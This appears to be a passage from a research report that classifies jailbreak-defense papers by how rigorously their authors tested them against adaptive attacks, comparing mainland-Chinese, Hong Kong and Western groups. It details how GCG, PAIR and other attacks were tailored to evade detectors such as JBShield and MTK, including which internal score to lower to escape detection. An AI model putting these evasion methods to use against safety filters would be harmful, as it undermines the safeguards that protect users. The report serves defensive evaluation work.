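No second coder checked the papers' levels in the following sections, so there is no kappa, and we don't know how often another coder would disagree. Readers can compare each level with the passage it is based on. Each of the two main groups has ten papers, so moving one paper between levels 1 and 2 would change its group's share of adaptive tests by ten percentage points.

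## Which papers are counted, and who counts as Chinese or Western

This comparison covers 24 named papers: ten led from mainland China, ten led from the West, and four border papers that fit neither group. They include both preprints and reviewed papers, cover both training methods and filters, and concentrate on models that work with text. The comparison has no complete sampling frame (the list or search that supplies the papers). The frame matters because two people who code every shared paper the same way can still report different shares of adaptive tests if they start from different lists. The 24 papers are also not a random sample, so any share calculated from them describes these papers and not the literature.

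### What a frame lets in

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table comparing 20 lines of research on jailbreak defenses, with the venue of the earliest paper in each. Sorting those venues by type shows how much a count limited to certain types of venue can leave out.

| Where the earliest paper appeared | Lines of research |
|---|---|
| Preprint only | 8 |
| AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML) | 6 |
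| Language conferences (ACL, EMNLP) | 5 |
| Journal (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) | 1 |
| Security conferences | 0 |

Counting only reviewed papers would exclude the eight preprints, which include Llama Guard, perplexity filters and erase-and-check, unless they have since passed review. The count would probably show more adaptive testing, because reviewers can ask for missing experiments. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) mentions the time limit of its rebuttal (the authors' reply to reviewers) when describing tests on two additional models. The review apparently prompted those tests, but they did not involve an informed attacker, so the effect of review on adaptive testing is conjecture. Excluding preprints could also make adaptive testing look less common, because the newest papers exist only as preprints and a count without them would miss any recent improvement.

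Preprints also create duplicates. SelfDefend began in February 2024 as a shorter paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, whose conclusion mentions only manual checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The full paper followed in June and includes attacks aimed at the defense itself. Treating the two as separate papers would count one defense twice, probably at different levels. Mia and colleagues preferred published versions to preprints in their survey, and this sample likewise counts each defense once.

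The type of conference probably also matters. Abad and colleagues counted backdoor defenses and found that papers at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker more often than papers at AI conferences did. Their nine conferences did not include ACL or EMNLP, where five of the 20 lines in the table above first appeared. Adding language conferences may lower the share of papers that consider an adaptive attacker, since the habit of attacking one's own defense comes from security and from research on image classifiers. This is a guess, because no count of adaptive tests at language conferences was found.

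If papers were chosen by citation count, the sample would be mostly older defenses that later researchers use for comparison. Wang and colleagues compared SelfDefend with seven defenses, and Hu and colleagues compared Gradient Cuff with six. Perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, Llama Guard and SafeDecoding are on both lists, and all four date from 2023 or early 2024. Older papers may have less adaptive testing because fewer people expected it then. But a paper may also attract citations partly because its tests were thorough. Neither list shows which effect is larger.

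Wang and colleagues study only text jailbreaks, not those that use images or sound. Including defenses for models that read images might raise the share of adaptive tests, because attacks on images need less computation than GCG does, but this is conjecture.

Whether to count training methods as defenses affects many papers. Xu and colleagues call fine-tuning one of the most prevalent types of defense, whereas *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* treats defenses based on prompts or fine-tuning as separate from guardrails. A list of papers drawn from that survey would therefore contain few training methods. It is also unclear what counts as a training method. In the table by Wang and colleagues, at least four of the 20 rows describe defenses that retrain or edit the model's parameters, but nine fall under a broader heading for defenses that change how the model itself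 works.

Training methods probably reduce the number of papers at level 0. If the defense is part of the model, any optimization attack that researchers run on that model automatically runs on the defended system. If the defense is a separate filter, they can generate the prompts without it and replay them later. Training methods may not increase the number of papers at level 2, because researchers can still run an unmodified algorithm on the trained model and stop there.

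Counting papers also requires a rule for separating jailbreaks from prompt injections. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy, so their survey excludes instructions that merely divert the model from its authorized task. A looser rule would bring in detectors like those Jia and colleagues criticized for lacking adaptive tests. This might lower the share of papers with adaptive tests, though that too is conjecture.

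### Comparing authors and comparing venues

"Chinese" can describe the people who wrote a paper or the journal or conference that accepted it. The distinction matters because mainland groups publish many of their defenses in English at international conferences. Papers can be grouped by author to study whether research groups in China test their defenses differently from groups in the West, or by venue to study whether editors and reviewers in China require different tests.

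If ten mainland groups all published defense-aware tests at NeurIPS, a reader could not tell from the papers alone whether the tests reflected the groups' habits or the demands of NeurIPS reviewers. It would help to compare them with Western papers from the same conference, which went through the same kind of review. A second comparison could be between the same mainland groups' papers at international conferences and in domestic journals. This would be less reliable, since groups may send their most thoroughly tested work to the conferences and other work to the journals.

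The 20 mainland-led and Western-led papers in the sample are grouped only by who led them. They are not matched by venue, so a difference between the two groups could come from where the papers were published. It could also come from the kinds of defense they propose, since a filter and a retrained model call for different tests.

### Affiliations instead of surnames

A paper counts as mainland-led if its first and corresponding authors give a main affiliation in mainland China, and as Western-led if they give one in North America, Europe or Australia. The corresponding author answers questions about the paper and is often a senior member of the group. A paper that fits neither rule cleanly is a border paper.

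The rule uses only first and corresponding authors because defense papers often have co-authors in several regions. SelfDefend's first and corresponding authors all work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), but their co-authors include researchers at the University of Oregon and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. If one Western co-author were enough to make a paper Western, SelfDefend would count as Western. Gradient Cuff would too, because its second author works at IBM Research in New York, although the other two work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

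Some papers, including Gradient Cuff, do not identify a corresponding author on the title page. For these, the first author's affiliation determines whether the paper counts as Chinese or Western. The classification then depends on one person, often a student, who may have moved to another country by the time the paper appears.

For companies, the location of the laboratory counts, not that of the headquarters. Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing is therefore a mainland affiliation, although Microsoft is American. Classifying by headquarters would also be defensible, because a laboratory's researchers may follow testing practices set by the parent company. They may also have learned their methods at nearby universities and still work with people there, and affiliations cannot separate these influences.

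Hong Kong belongs to neither group. Its universities have their own research funders, and both Hong Kong-led papers coded below acknowledge local funders: the Research Grants Council and the bank HSBC for SelfDefend, and the Hong Kong Jockey Club for Gradient Cuff. But many researchers there have close ties to the mainland. Keeping these papers separate lets a reader add them to the mainland group and see what changes.

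Surnames would be a much worse guide, because they don't show where a group worked when it tested its defense. Pin-Yu Chen, the second author of *Gradient Cuff*, works in New York. Justin Curl, a co-author of a paper on the Self-Reminder defense, gives his affiliation as Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sorting by surname would probably have misplaced both. Such errors would not be rare, because many surnames are shared by families in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and North America. They would tend to move Western-led papers into the Chinese group, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

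### The four border papers

All four border papers first appeared in 2023 or 2024, so they show how researchers tested defenses at that time rather than current practice. The defenses protect models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

#### SelfDefend

SelfDefend runs two language models side by side. One begins to answer the request while the other, called the shadow model, checks it. The system releases the answer only if the shadow model finds no problem. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the shadow model, both from Llama 2, on GPT-4's judgments of 38,961 prompts. The direct version looks for a harmful passage in the request. The intent version summarizes what the user wants, then judges the summary.

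The main comparison covers ten kinds of attack and six protected models, but alone it would rate only level 0. Wang and colleagues took some prompts from existing collections, optimized the GCG strings on a different model, Vicuna, and generated the rest against the protected model without the shadow model in place. In a separate robustness section, they ran three generic algorithms, PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, against the whole system, which is a level 1 test. This changed the results for some combinations. For example, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on 17% of requests instead of 3% when the direct version protected GPT-3.5.

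The SelfDefend paper then tests attacks that handle the protected model and the shadow model separately within one prompt. These attacks account for SelfDefend's structure, so the paper reaches level 2. The table lists their success rates beside those of the same algorithms in the main comparison, with Llama 2 as the protected model.

| Algorithm | Direct version, main comparison | Direct version, tailored attack | Intent version, main comparison | Intent version, tailored attack |
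|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| RLbreaker | 2% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 1% | 11% | 1% | 1% |

The tailored attacks succeeded far more often than the untailored ones against the direct version, though GCG may have improved partly because it no longer relied on strings made for Vicuna. Tailoring did not help against the intent version. Untailored PAIR and TAP succeeded on 23% and 22% of requests there, while the best tailored attack succeeded on 4%. The 2.3% average that Wang and colleagues report for the tailored attacks is therefore poor evidence that the intent version is strong.

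Another result raises a similar doubt. Wang and colleagues also attacked the shadow models alone, and GCG succeeded against the direct version on only 8% of requests. In the two-part attack, however, 32% of the prompts got past both models, so at least 32% got past the shadow model. If both tests used the same requests, the attack on the shadow model alone missed many prompts that would have worked, even though it should have been the easier task. The same test looks much more favorable to the shadow model when it is compared with other detectors, since GCG succeeded against Llama Guard every time.

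Wang and colleagues also tested prompt injection, using an existing method and direct access to the shadow model's output. They misled the direct version on 21% of requests and the intent version on 17%. The test did not include the protected model, which might have refused some of the requests itself, but the result again suggests that the intent version is easier to fool than the tailored attacks imply.

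SelfDefend stays at level 2. Wang and colleagues used three tailored methods, which could support level 3, but the budget was ordinary and no outside attackers took part. Their general settings allow RLbreaker 10,000 queries, LLM-Fuzzer 1,000 queries and GCG 500 steps, and they report no larger allowance for the tailored attacks in the robustness section. They put the cost of using OpenAI's models for the entire study at about $2,000.

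#### Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff relies on the fact that a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. It works in two steps. First it puts the request x to the model N times and calculates:

- f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

If f(x) is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time, the system blocks the request. Otherwise it makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the words of the request and measures how f responds. From these measurements it estimates the gradient, g(x), and it blocks the request if the size of the gradient exceeds a threshold t:

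- block if f(x) < 0.5 or ‖g(x)‖ > t

Hu and colleagues observed that f tends to change more steeply for malicious requests than for harmless ones. They set the threshold so the system would refuse at most 5% of a set of harmless requests. With N = 10 and ten random changes, checking one request takes up to 110 queries to the model, though a request blocked in the first step takes only ten.

The Gradient Cuff paper describes three of its attacks as adaptive, but only one meets the strict definition. Adaptive-PAIR and Adaptive-TAP run the usual algorithms with Gradient Cuff in place, so the attacker receives a refusal whenever the detector blocks a prompt. These are level 1 tests because the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. In Adaptive-GCG, the attacker has the model's parameters and details of Gradient Cuff, and uses a version of GCG modified to reduce the gradient that the detector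 measures. This attack brings the paper to level 2.

Hu and colleagues report refusal rates for 100 harmful requests. Subtracting these from 100% gives the ASRs below.

| Attack | Vicuna, ordinary version | Vicuna, "adaptive" version | Llama 2, ordinary version | Llama 2, "adaptive" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 31% | 64% | 23% | 22% |
| TAP | 43% | 44% | 5% | 10% |
| GCG | 11% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

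The largest increase came from PAIR, an attack that uses no information about the defense. Running it against the defended system instead of replaying its prompts doubled its success on Vicuna. Adaptive-GCG, the attack tailored to the defense, made little difference. A paper that had run only Adaptive-GCG would have reached the same level on the scale, but Gradient Cuff would have appeared much stronger.

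Hu and colleagues investigated why the tailored attack on Gradient Cuff failed. On Vicuna, the attack lowered the median size of the gradient from 876 to 636, still far above the detector's threshold of 131. They explain that it had to find text that worked on the original request and on all the randomly changed copies at once, which made the search much harder. This could mean that Gradient Cuff is difficult to defeat, or that the search needed more steps or a better method. They used 1,000 steps for ordinary GCG and list no separate budget for the adaptive version. Their analysis makes the test more informative than a success rate alone, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

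These results are a poor basis for ranking the two defenses. Both teams mainly counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, which can count a harmless answer as a jailbreak. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead, the average success rate of six ordinary attacks on Vicuna with Gradient Cuff fell from 25.7% to 13.0%.

#### Self-Reminder and GradSafe

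Self-Reminder shows how hard it can be to assign a paper to a country. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, propose adding text around each user's message that reminds the model to respond responsibly. According to the *Supplementary Information* to their preprint, one joint first author worked at HKUST and the other at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. The corresponding author worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Two of the three lead authors had mainland affiliations, and the paper would count as mainland-led if not for the HKUST affiliation. If Microsoft Research Asia were classified by Microsoft's US headquarters instead, the three would belong to three different regions.

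This report gives the Self-Reminder paper no level. Hu and colleagues say the defense's developers tested it against adaptive attacks, but they also call their own runs of PAIR and TAP adaptive, and those reach only level 1. We therefore can't tell from their remark whether anyone altered an attack to counter the reminder.

*GradSafe* (2024) also has no level. Its detector pairs a prompt with a word of compliance and calculates the gradients of the model's error for that pair. It then compares those gradients with the ones for unsafe prompts, using only the parameters whose gradients are similar across known jailbreaks but different for safe prompts. The method needs access to the model's parameters but no further training. *GradSafe* is provisionally counted as a border paper until someone confirms its authors' affiliations on the title page.

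| Border paper | First author | Corresponding author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | HKUST | HKUST | 2 |
| Gradient Cuff | Chinese University of Hong Kong | None identified | 2 |
| Self-Reminder | HKUST; University of Science and Technology of China, Hefei | Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing | Not coded |
| GradSafe | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not coded |

Both coded papers come from Hong Kong and reach level 2, although in each the tailored attack seems weak against at least one version of the defense. Two papers are too few to describe testing practice in Hong Kong.

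### Venues based in China

The sample does not include Chinese-language journals such as the *Journal of Software*, the *Chinese Journal of Computers* and the *Journal of Cyber Security*; English-language journals run from China; or two conferences on language processing, CCL and NLPCC. These venues were not searched, so their absence is not evidence that they publish few jailbreak defenses or that those defenses are weakly tested.

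The existing English-language material does not fill the gap. The table by Wang and colleagues lists 20 lines of research, none with a China-based venue. Mia and colleagues searched Google Scholar, three publishers' or societies' libraries, a preprint server and OpenReview, which hosts conference reviews. None of these sources specializes in Chinese-language journals, and their listed search terms are in English.

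A search in Chinese could combine the terms for large language model (大语言模型), jailbreak (越狱) and defense (防御). It should not require the term for adaptive attack (自适应攻击), because it would then find mainly papers that discuss such attacks, and the share with adaptive tests would come out too high. The coder would have to collect the defense papers first and then read how the researchers tested each defense. English-language journals edited in China but published by international companies would need a separate rule.

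The missing papers could change the comparison in either direction. Chinese groups that publish at international conferences face the same reviewers as Western groups, which may make their testing similar. If reviewers at domestic venues require less adaptive testing, a sample drawn mostly from international conferences and English preprints would hide a real difference between Chinese and Western practice. If they require more, the sample would understate how often Chinese researchers run adaptive tests. Both possibilities are conjecture, and the mainland-led papers coded in the next section cannot distinguish between them.

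## How mainland Chinese groups tested their defenses

Four of the ten mainland-led papers have been coded on the scale so far, so the share at each level is not yet known. JBShield and MTK each altered an attack to counter their own defense (level 2). EDDF ran published attack algorithms without altering them (level 1), and TERM appears to have replayed fixed prompts (level 0).

### Selecting the ten papers

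The sample includes seven papers chosen by name: JBShield, STAIR, a January 2026 preprint on probing a model's safety awareness while it generates text, and four older defenses (Goal Prioritization, In-Context Defense, Prompt Adversarial Tuning and Jailbreak Antidote). JBShield was already known to include a tailored test when it was added to the sample, so its inclusion is not evidence of how common such tests are.

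The other three come from a search of the preprint server arXiv for "jailbreak defense large language model" from January 2025 onward. The rule was to take the first three results that were mainland-led papers proposing a defense, whatever tests they contained. The top result, Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, did not qualify because its authors work at the National University of Singapore. The next two results were the papers on MTK and EDDF.

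TERM is a provisional choice because two papers ranked above it are still unchecked. It came from a repeat of the search that started in March 2025. If either of the two papers proposes a defense and was led by a mainland group, it should replace TERM.

### JBShield

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it reads harmful and harmless prompts. The paper uses "toxic concept" for the main direction in which these two sets of numbers differ. Comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful prompts gives a second direction, the "jailbreak concept." According to the paper, a model still recognizes a jailbreak prompt as harmful, but the jailbreak concept pushes it to comply anyway.

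JBShield measures how strongly a new prompt shows each concept. If s_t is the toxic score, s_j the jailbreak score, and T_t and T_j their thresholds, the detector applies this rule:

- flag the prompt if s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j

When a prompt is flagged, a second component adds the toxic direction to the model's internal state and subtracts the jailbreak direction, so that the model itself should produce a safe answer. The method requires no retraining, but for each type of attack it needs 30 jailbreak prompts, along with 30 harmful and 30 harmless ones, to set the directions and thresholds.

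The paper's first and corresponding authors work at Wuhan University, with co-authors in Xi'an, Hong Kong and Buffalo, New York. USENIX Security accepted the paper for 2025. It contains tests at three levels of the scale, all on five small open models from 2023 and 2024.

#### Replays and reruns

To test the detector, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran nine attacks on the five models at default settings, without the defense, and checked how many of the resulting 32,600 jailbreak prompts the detector caught. Average accuracy was 95%, but the test only replayed those prompts, so it would earn only level 0. The researchers had also given the detector 30 examples of each attack it had to recognize. When they gave it examples of one attack and tested it on another, accuracy on the Mistral-7B model mostly stayed above 84%. The exception was an attack called Puzzler, for which accuracy averaged around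 75% and the average hid many errors.

The detector's toxic score also seems to partly reflect the text around a request, at least on Mistral-7B. The researchers replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one. The detector still classified 692 of these prompts as toxic on Mistral-7B, but only 23 on Llama-2-7B.

The test of the full system was harder. For five of the nine attacks, the researchers generated 50 new prompts against the defended model, which is a level 1 test. For the other four, they reused old prompts. They report that JBShield cut the average ASR from 61% to 2%, though the entries in their table average closer to 3%.

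Results varied widely between the models in that average. Nearly every attack failed on Llama-3-8B, but the GCG algorithm still succeeded on 36% of requests on Mistral-7B, where the detector had caught replayed GCG prompts with 97% accuracy. Some of the gap may come from the second component, which can fail to produce a safe answer even after the detector has flagged the prompt. But the replay result alone would have made GCG look like a minor problem on Mistral-7B.

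#### The tailored attacks

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues then altered three algorithms, GCG, AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer, to counter JBShield. The unaltered versions search for a prompt that makes the model comply. The altered versions also had to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, the reverse of what JBShield does to a flagged prompt. The researchers generated 50 prompts for each model. The table compares the results with those of the unaltered algorithms where the paper reports both.

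| Model | GCG, unaltered | GCG, altered | AutoDAN, unaltered | AutoDAN, altered | LLM-Fuzzer, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original paper confirms the reported 0% on Llama-3-8B for all three altered attacks. However, its text appears to misstate the average ASR for the altered AutoDAN attack as 0.4%, when the five entries average 3.6%. The 0.4% figure is correct for LLM-Fuzzer, so someone may have copied it to the wrong place.

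A result of 0 out of 50 does not rule out a low success rate. If the true ASR were 5.8%, all 50 attempts would fail about one time in 20 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). More importantly, unaltered GCG and AutoDAN also scored 0% against JBShield on Llama-3-8B. Tailoring them did not raise that score, so the result is equally consistent with a strong defense and poorly tailored attacks.

Results on the other models suggest that the altered GCG attack was poorly tailored to the defense. On Mistral-7B it succeeded on 7 of 50 requests, compared with 18 for the unaltered version. On Vicuna-7B it never succeeded, while the unaltered version succeeded on 9 of 50. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the unaltered attack, so the altered version's lower success rate understates the risk. AutoDAN, by contrast, failed against every defended model until the researchers altered it, after which it succeeded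 on 18% of requests on Vicuna-7B.

One possible reason for GCG's decline is that the extra goals made the search harder. The paper doesn't report how many steps the altered attacks ran, so it is unclear whether they ran long enough to offset this. Another possible reason is that the two experiments measured different things. According to the text, the altered attacks were designed to get past the mitigation, the component that changes the model's internal state, but the caption of the results table mentions only the detector.

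Another problem is that the altered attacks tried to raise the jailbreak score, which helps against the mitigation but does nothing to avoid detection. The detector flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both reach their thresholds, so an attacker can escape it by lowering either one. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake in a test of image detectors. A tester could instead have tried to lower the toxic score. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) later reported ASRs of up to 53.4% against the detector on Llama-3-8B with an attack that did this.

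Judging errors are a less likely explanation for the low numbers. The researchers used an automated judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, and compared its verdicts with their own labels on 50 prompts per attack. For GCG and AutoDAN, the verdicts closely matched the labels on all five models.

JBShield is at level 2. The altered attacks use the two concepts the defense depends on, so the simulated attacker knew how the defense worked and could read the model's internal state. The three tailored methods could support level 3, but the paper doesn't report a large budget, and no outside attackers took part.

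### TERM: the same prompts with and without the defense

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the fixed directions that defenses like JBShield rely on. They plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B for seven families of jailbreak prompts and found that the families lay in different regions, and that some overlapped with harmless prompts. TERM therefore looks for a change in the model's behavior during a response.

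The signal it uses is attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes the next one. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads that weight, from near 0 when it concentrates on a few words to near 1 when it spreads it widely. TERM records the entropy near the end of the prompt as a baseline, H_base, and compares it with the entropy over the most recent words, H_t:

- deviation = H_t − H_base − δ

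The margin δ stops small increases from counting. TERM rescales the deviation and averages it over time into a control signal C, which lies between 0 and 1 and stays high only if the change persists. It then multiplies what one chosen layer adds to the model's internal state by a factor ω:

- ω = 1 − βC, with a lower limit of −1

When C is close to 0, the layer works almost as usual. As C grows, TERM weakens the layer's contribution and can eventually reverse it. The constant β sets the strength of this effect. The method needs no further training or second model.

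Dang and colleagues tested TERM with seven jailbreak attacks on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They report that TERM stopped an average of 97.00% of attacks on one of their three main models and 98.43% on another, which correspond to attack success rates of about 3% and 2%. They used identical prompts, settings and judging procedures for each model with and without TERM, so any difference must come from the defense. Using identical prompts also means that no attack changed in response to TERM.

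The paper is coded as level 0, but the coding is marked uncertain because it rests on one sentence about identical prompts. The first and corresponding authors work at Nanjing University, and the paper lists no venue. A level 1 test would rerun the search algorithms with TERM switched on, as the JBShield team did for five attacks. A defense-aware attacker would also look for prompts that keep the entropy close to its baseline, leaving TERM little to react to. The reported 3% does not show how TERM would perform in either case.

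### EDDF: standard algorithms under the name of adaptive attacks

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an input filter called EDDF. A language model reads a collection of known jailbreak prompts and writes a short summary of the strategy behind each, such as assigning the model a character without morals. EDDF stores these summaries in a database. When a user sends a request, the model summarizes it in the same way, and EDDF retrieves up to five stored summaries that resemble it closely enough. The model then uses these as examples to decide whether the request is harmful.

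The first authors work at four mainland universities and the corresponding author at Peking University. The paper names no venue.

In the main experiment, the researchers used jailbreak prompts from public collections and rewrote them with eight published methods, for instance by translating or encoding them. EDDF's ASR was 5.82% on the original prompts and 5.71% on the rewritten ones, while the best of the seven comparison defenses had an ASR of 25.41% on the rewritten prompts. However, EDDF's database had been built from the same original prompts, so the experiment tested it only on those prompts and variants of them. The result also depended on a capable model, since EDDF's ASR rose to about 25% with two smaller models.

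An appendix adds what Xiang and colleagues call adaptive attacks. They ran two algorithms, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, with the Vicuna-7B model as the target.

| Defense | ASR, GPTFuzzer | ASR, PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% |
| Self-Reminder | 91% | 12% |
| Intention Analysis | 46% | 4% |
| EDDF | 0% | 0% |

The researchers kept the default settings of a public attack toolkit, except that they changed which harmful requests the algorithms used and which model judged the answers. They made neither change in response to EDDF, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the filter, so the test reaches level 1. This rating is somewhat uncertain because the appendix does not state that EDDF was in place while the algorithms searched, though the separate results for each defense imply that it was. If the researchers instead generated the prompts on the unprotected model, the paper belongs at level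 0.

GPTFuzzer's zero is more informative than PAIR's. GPTFuzzer succeeded on almost every request when there was no defense, so its failure against EDDF shows that the filter blocked a strong generic attack. PAIR could hardly have revealed a weakness in any filter, since it succeeded on only 12% of requests even without a defense.

Unlike the JBShield researchers, the EDDF researchers did not test an attack aimed at how their framework makes its decision. They write in their limitations section that EDDF cannot defend against attacks whose strategy is not already in the database, so an informed tester would start by searching for such strategies and measuring how often they work. A tester could also target the language model that writes the summaries, since it has to read the attacker's text and might be misled by it. EDDF may withstand both attacks, but a default run of PAIR or GPTFuzzer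 would find these weaknesses only by accident.

### MTK: a tailored attack with a partial success

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, propose a detector that also reads the model's internal state, but uses every layer. The detector keeps a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. For a new prompt, it sorts the whole bank by similarity at each layer and notes how high the nearest harmless prompts rank. This gives one number per layer:

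- r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_L), where r_ℓ is the rank of the nearest harmless prompts at layer ℓ

A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbors at every layer, so its ranks stay low. According to the researchers, a jailbreak prompt tends to move between malicious and harmless neighbors from one layer to the next. MTK uses a standard outlier detector that learns the usual pattern from harmless prompts alone, so it needs no jailbreak examples, and flags any prompt that departs too far from that pattern.

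The paper counts as mainland-led because its title page marks no corresponding author and its first author works at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The last author works at Griffith University in Australia, so a reader who treats the last author as the leader would call the paper a borderline case. The paper names no venue.

#### How the attack works

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the attacker full access to the model's parameters and to the detector. They start from GCG and change what it tries to minimize:

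- (1 − λ) × (loss for failing to make the model comply) + λ × (loss for looking suspicious to the detector)

The weight λ balances the two aims. For MTK, the second loss pulls a prompt's internal state toward the harmless reference prompts and away from the malicious ones. The researchers compared several versions of this loss and reported the strongest.

An attack on a detector succeeds only if the model complies and the detector misses the prompt. The researchers combine the two rates by multiplication:

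| Model | Model complied | Detector caught the prompt | Both complied and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 76% | 17% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 85% | 13% |

The abstract mentions only the 85% figure from Vicuna. On Llama-2-7B, MTK missed 5% of ordinary GCG prompts and 24% of the tailored ones. Unlike the altered GCG attack on JBShield, this one evaded detection noticeably more often than the generic version.

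Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on four earlier detectors, writing a separate loss for each. The average joint success rate was 60% on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B, far above the figures for MTK. The comparison is fair only if they attacked their own detector as effectively as they attacked the others.

#### How far to trust the figures

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if a prompt's chance of escaping detection is independent of whether it makes the model comply. If the rates for Llama-2-7B describe the same prompts, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, depending on the overlap. For Vicuna-7B, the range is 3% to 15%. Counting the prompts that both escaped detection and made the model comply would have given the joint rate directly.

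The choice of λ may also make the detector look more effective than it is. To compare detectors, the researchers used the setting at which the model complied most often, whereas a real attacker would use the one with the highest joint rate. A larger λ might have reduced compliance but let more prompts past the detector.

GCG needs gradients to guide its search, but a ranking has no useful gradient, because a small change to a prompt usually leaves the order of its neighbors the same and occasionally changes it abruptly. The researchers recognize this and use distance as a substitute. MTK may therefore only look strong, like the image defenses with obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues broke. A search that used only the detector's final score, without any gradient, would help show how much of MTK's resistance is real.

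MTK is at level 2. The attacker was well informed and the attack was aimed at the defense, but it used only variations on one algorithm, and the threat model has no stated budget. The two models in the main adaptive comparison date from 2023, so even a sound result would not show how well the detector works with newer models.

### The six papers without a level

The six uncoded papers cover several kinds of defense. In *STAIR* (2025), the model reasons through a request step by step before giving its final answer, and considers safety if it notices a risk. The defense in the January 2026 preprint checks for signs, during the response, that the model recognizes the content as harmful. Coding the tests in these two papers could show us more about recent practice.

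The other four date from before 2025 and would count as history:

- Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness.
- In-Context Defense (ICD) shows the model examples of refusals before it answers.
- Prompt Adversarial Tuning optimizes a piece of protective text that accompanies each request.
- Jailbreak Antidote adjusts a small part of the model's internal state as it runs.

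None of these descriptions shows how the researchers tested the defense, and results from other groups cannot supply that information. For example, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran GCG against ICD, and the attack's success rate ranged from 10% on Llama-3-8B to 80% on Vicuna-7B. But they did not build ICD, so their result does not affect the original paper's level.

The affiliations of the six papers' lead authors also need checking. No named paper has been replaced so far, but any that turns out not to be mainland-led would be replaced using the search rule.

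### Practice within the group

| Defense | Date | Venue | Strongest test by its own developers | ASR in that test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 2025 | USENIX Security | Three altered algorithms | 0% to 18% | 2 |
| MTK | 2026 | None named | GCG altered for the detector | 13% and 17% | 2 |
| EDDF | 2025 | None named | Unaltered PAIR and GPTFuzzer | 0% | 1 (uncertain) |
| TERM | 2026 | None named | Identical prompts with and without the defense | About 2% and 3% | 0 (uncertain) |
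| STAIR | 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| In-decoding probing | 2026 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Goal Prioritization | Before 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| In-Context Defense | Before 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Before 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
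| Jailbreak Antidote | Before 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Two of the ten papers contain a defense-aware attack, and two do not. The share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the other six. The three papers found by search are the better guide to ordinary practice because nobody selected them for how they tested their defenses. One is at level 0, one at level 1 and one at level 2. With so few papers, this shows only that mainland groups do not all test in the same way.

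The kind of defense may explain part of the difference. JBShield and MTK both calculate a score from the model's internal state, and researchers can add that score, or something close to it, to the loss that GCG minimizes. EDDF decides through several rounds of written text, so a tailored attack would take more work to design. But TERM also reads the model's internal state, and its developers seem to have tested it only with replayed attacks, so the difficulty of designing a tailored attack cannot be the whole explanation.

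The two defenses whose developers tested them hardest have the highest attack success rates in the table. The MTK team gave its attacker the detector and reported a 17% success rate. EDDF's rate was 0%, but its attacker knew nothing about the filter, so the lower figure doesn't show that EDDF is the stronger defense.

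## How Western groups tested their defenses

Only two of the ten Western-led papers have a level so far. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, is at level 2 because its developers designed attacks against it. GuardrailAgent, from the CISPA research center in Germany, is provisionally at level 0. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper could be at level 3 because the company paid outsiders to attack the defense, but that depends on what the outsiders knew and which version they attacked.

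### Selecting the ten papers

Six of the papers were chosen by name: RTV, Constitutional Classifiers and four older defenses (SmoothLLM, Robust Prompt Optimization, Circuit Breakers and SafeDecoding). None has needed replacing so far, though the affiliations of the older papers' lead authors still need checking.

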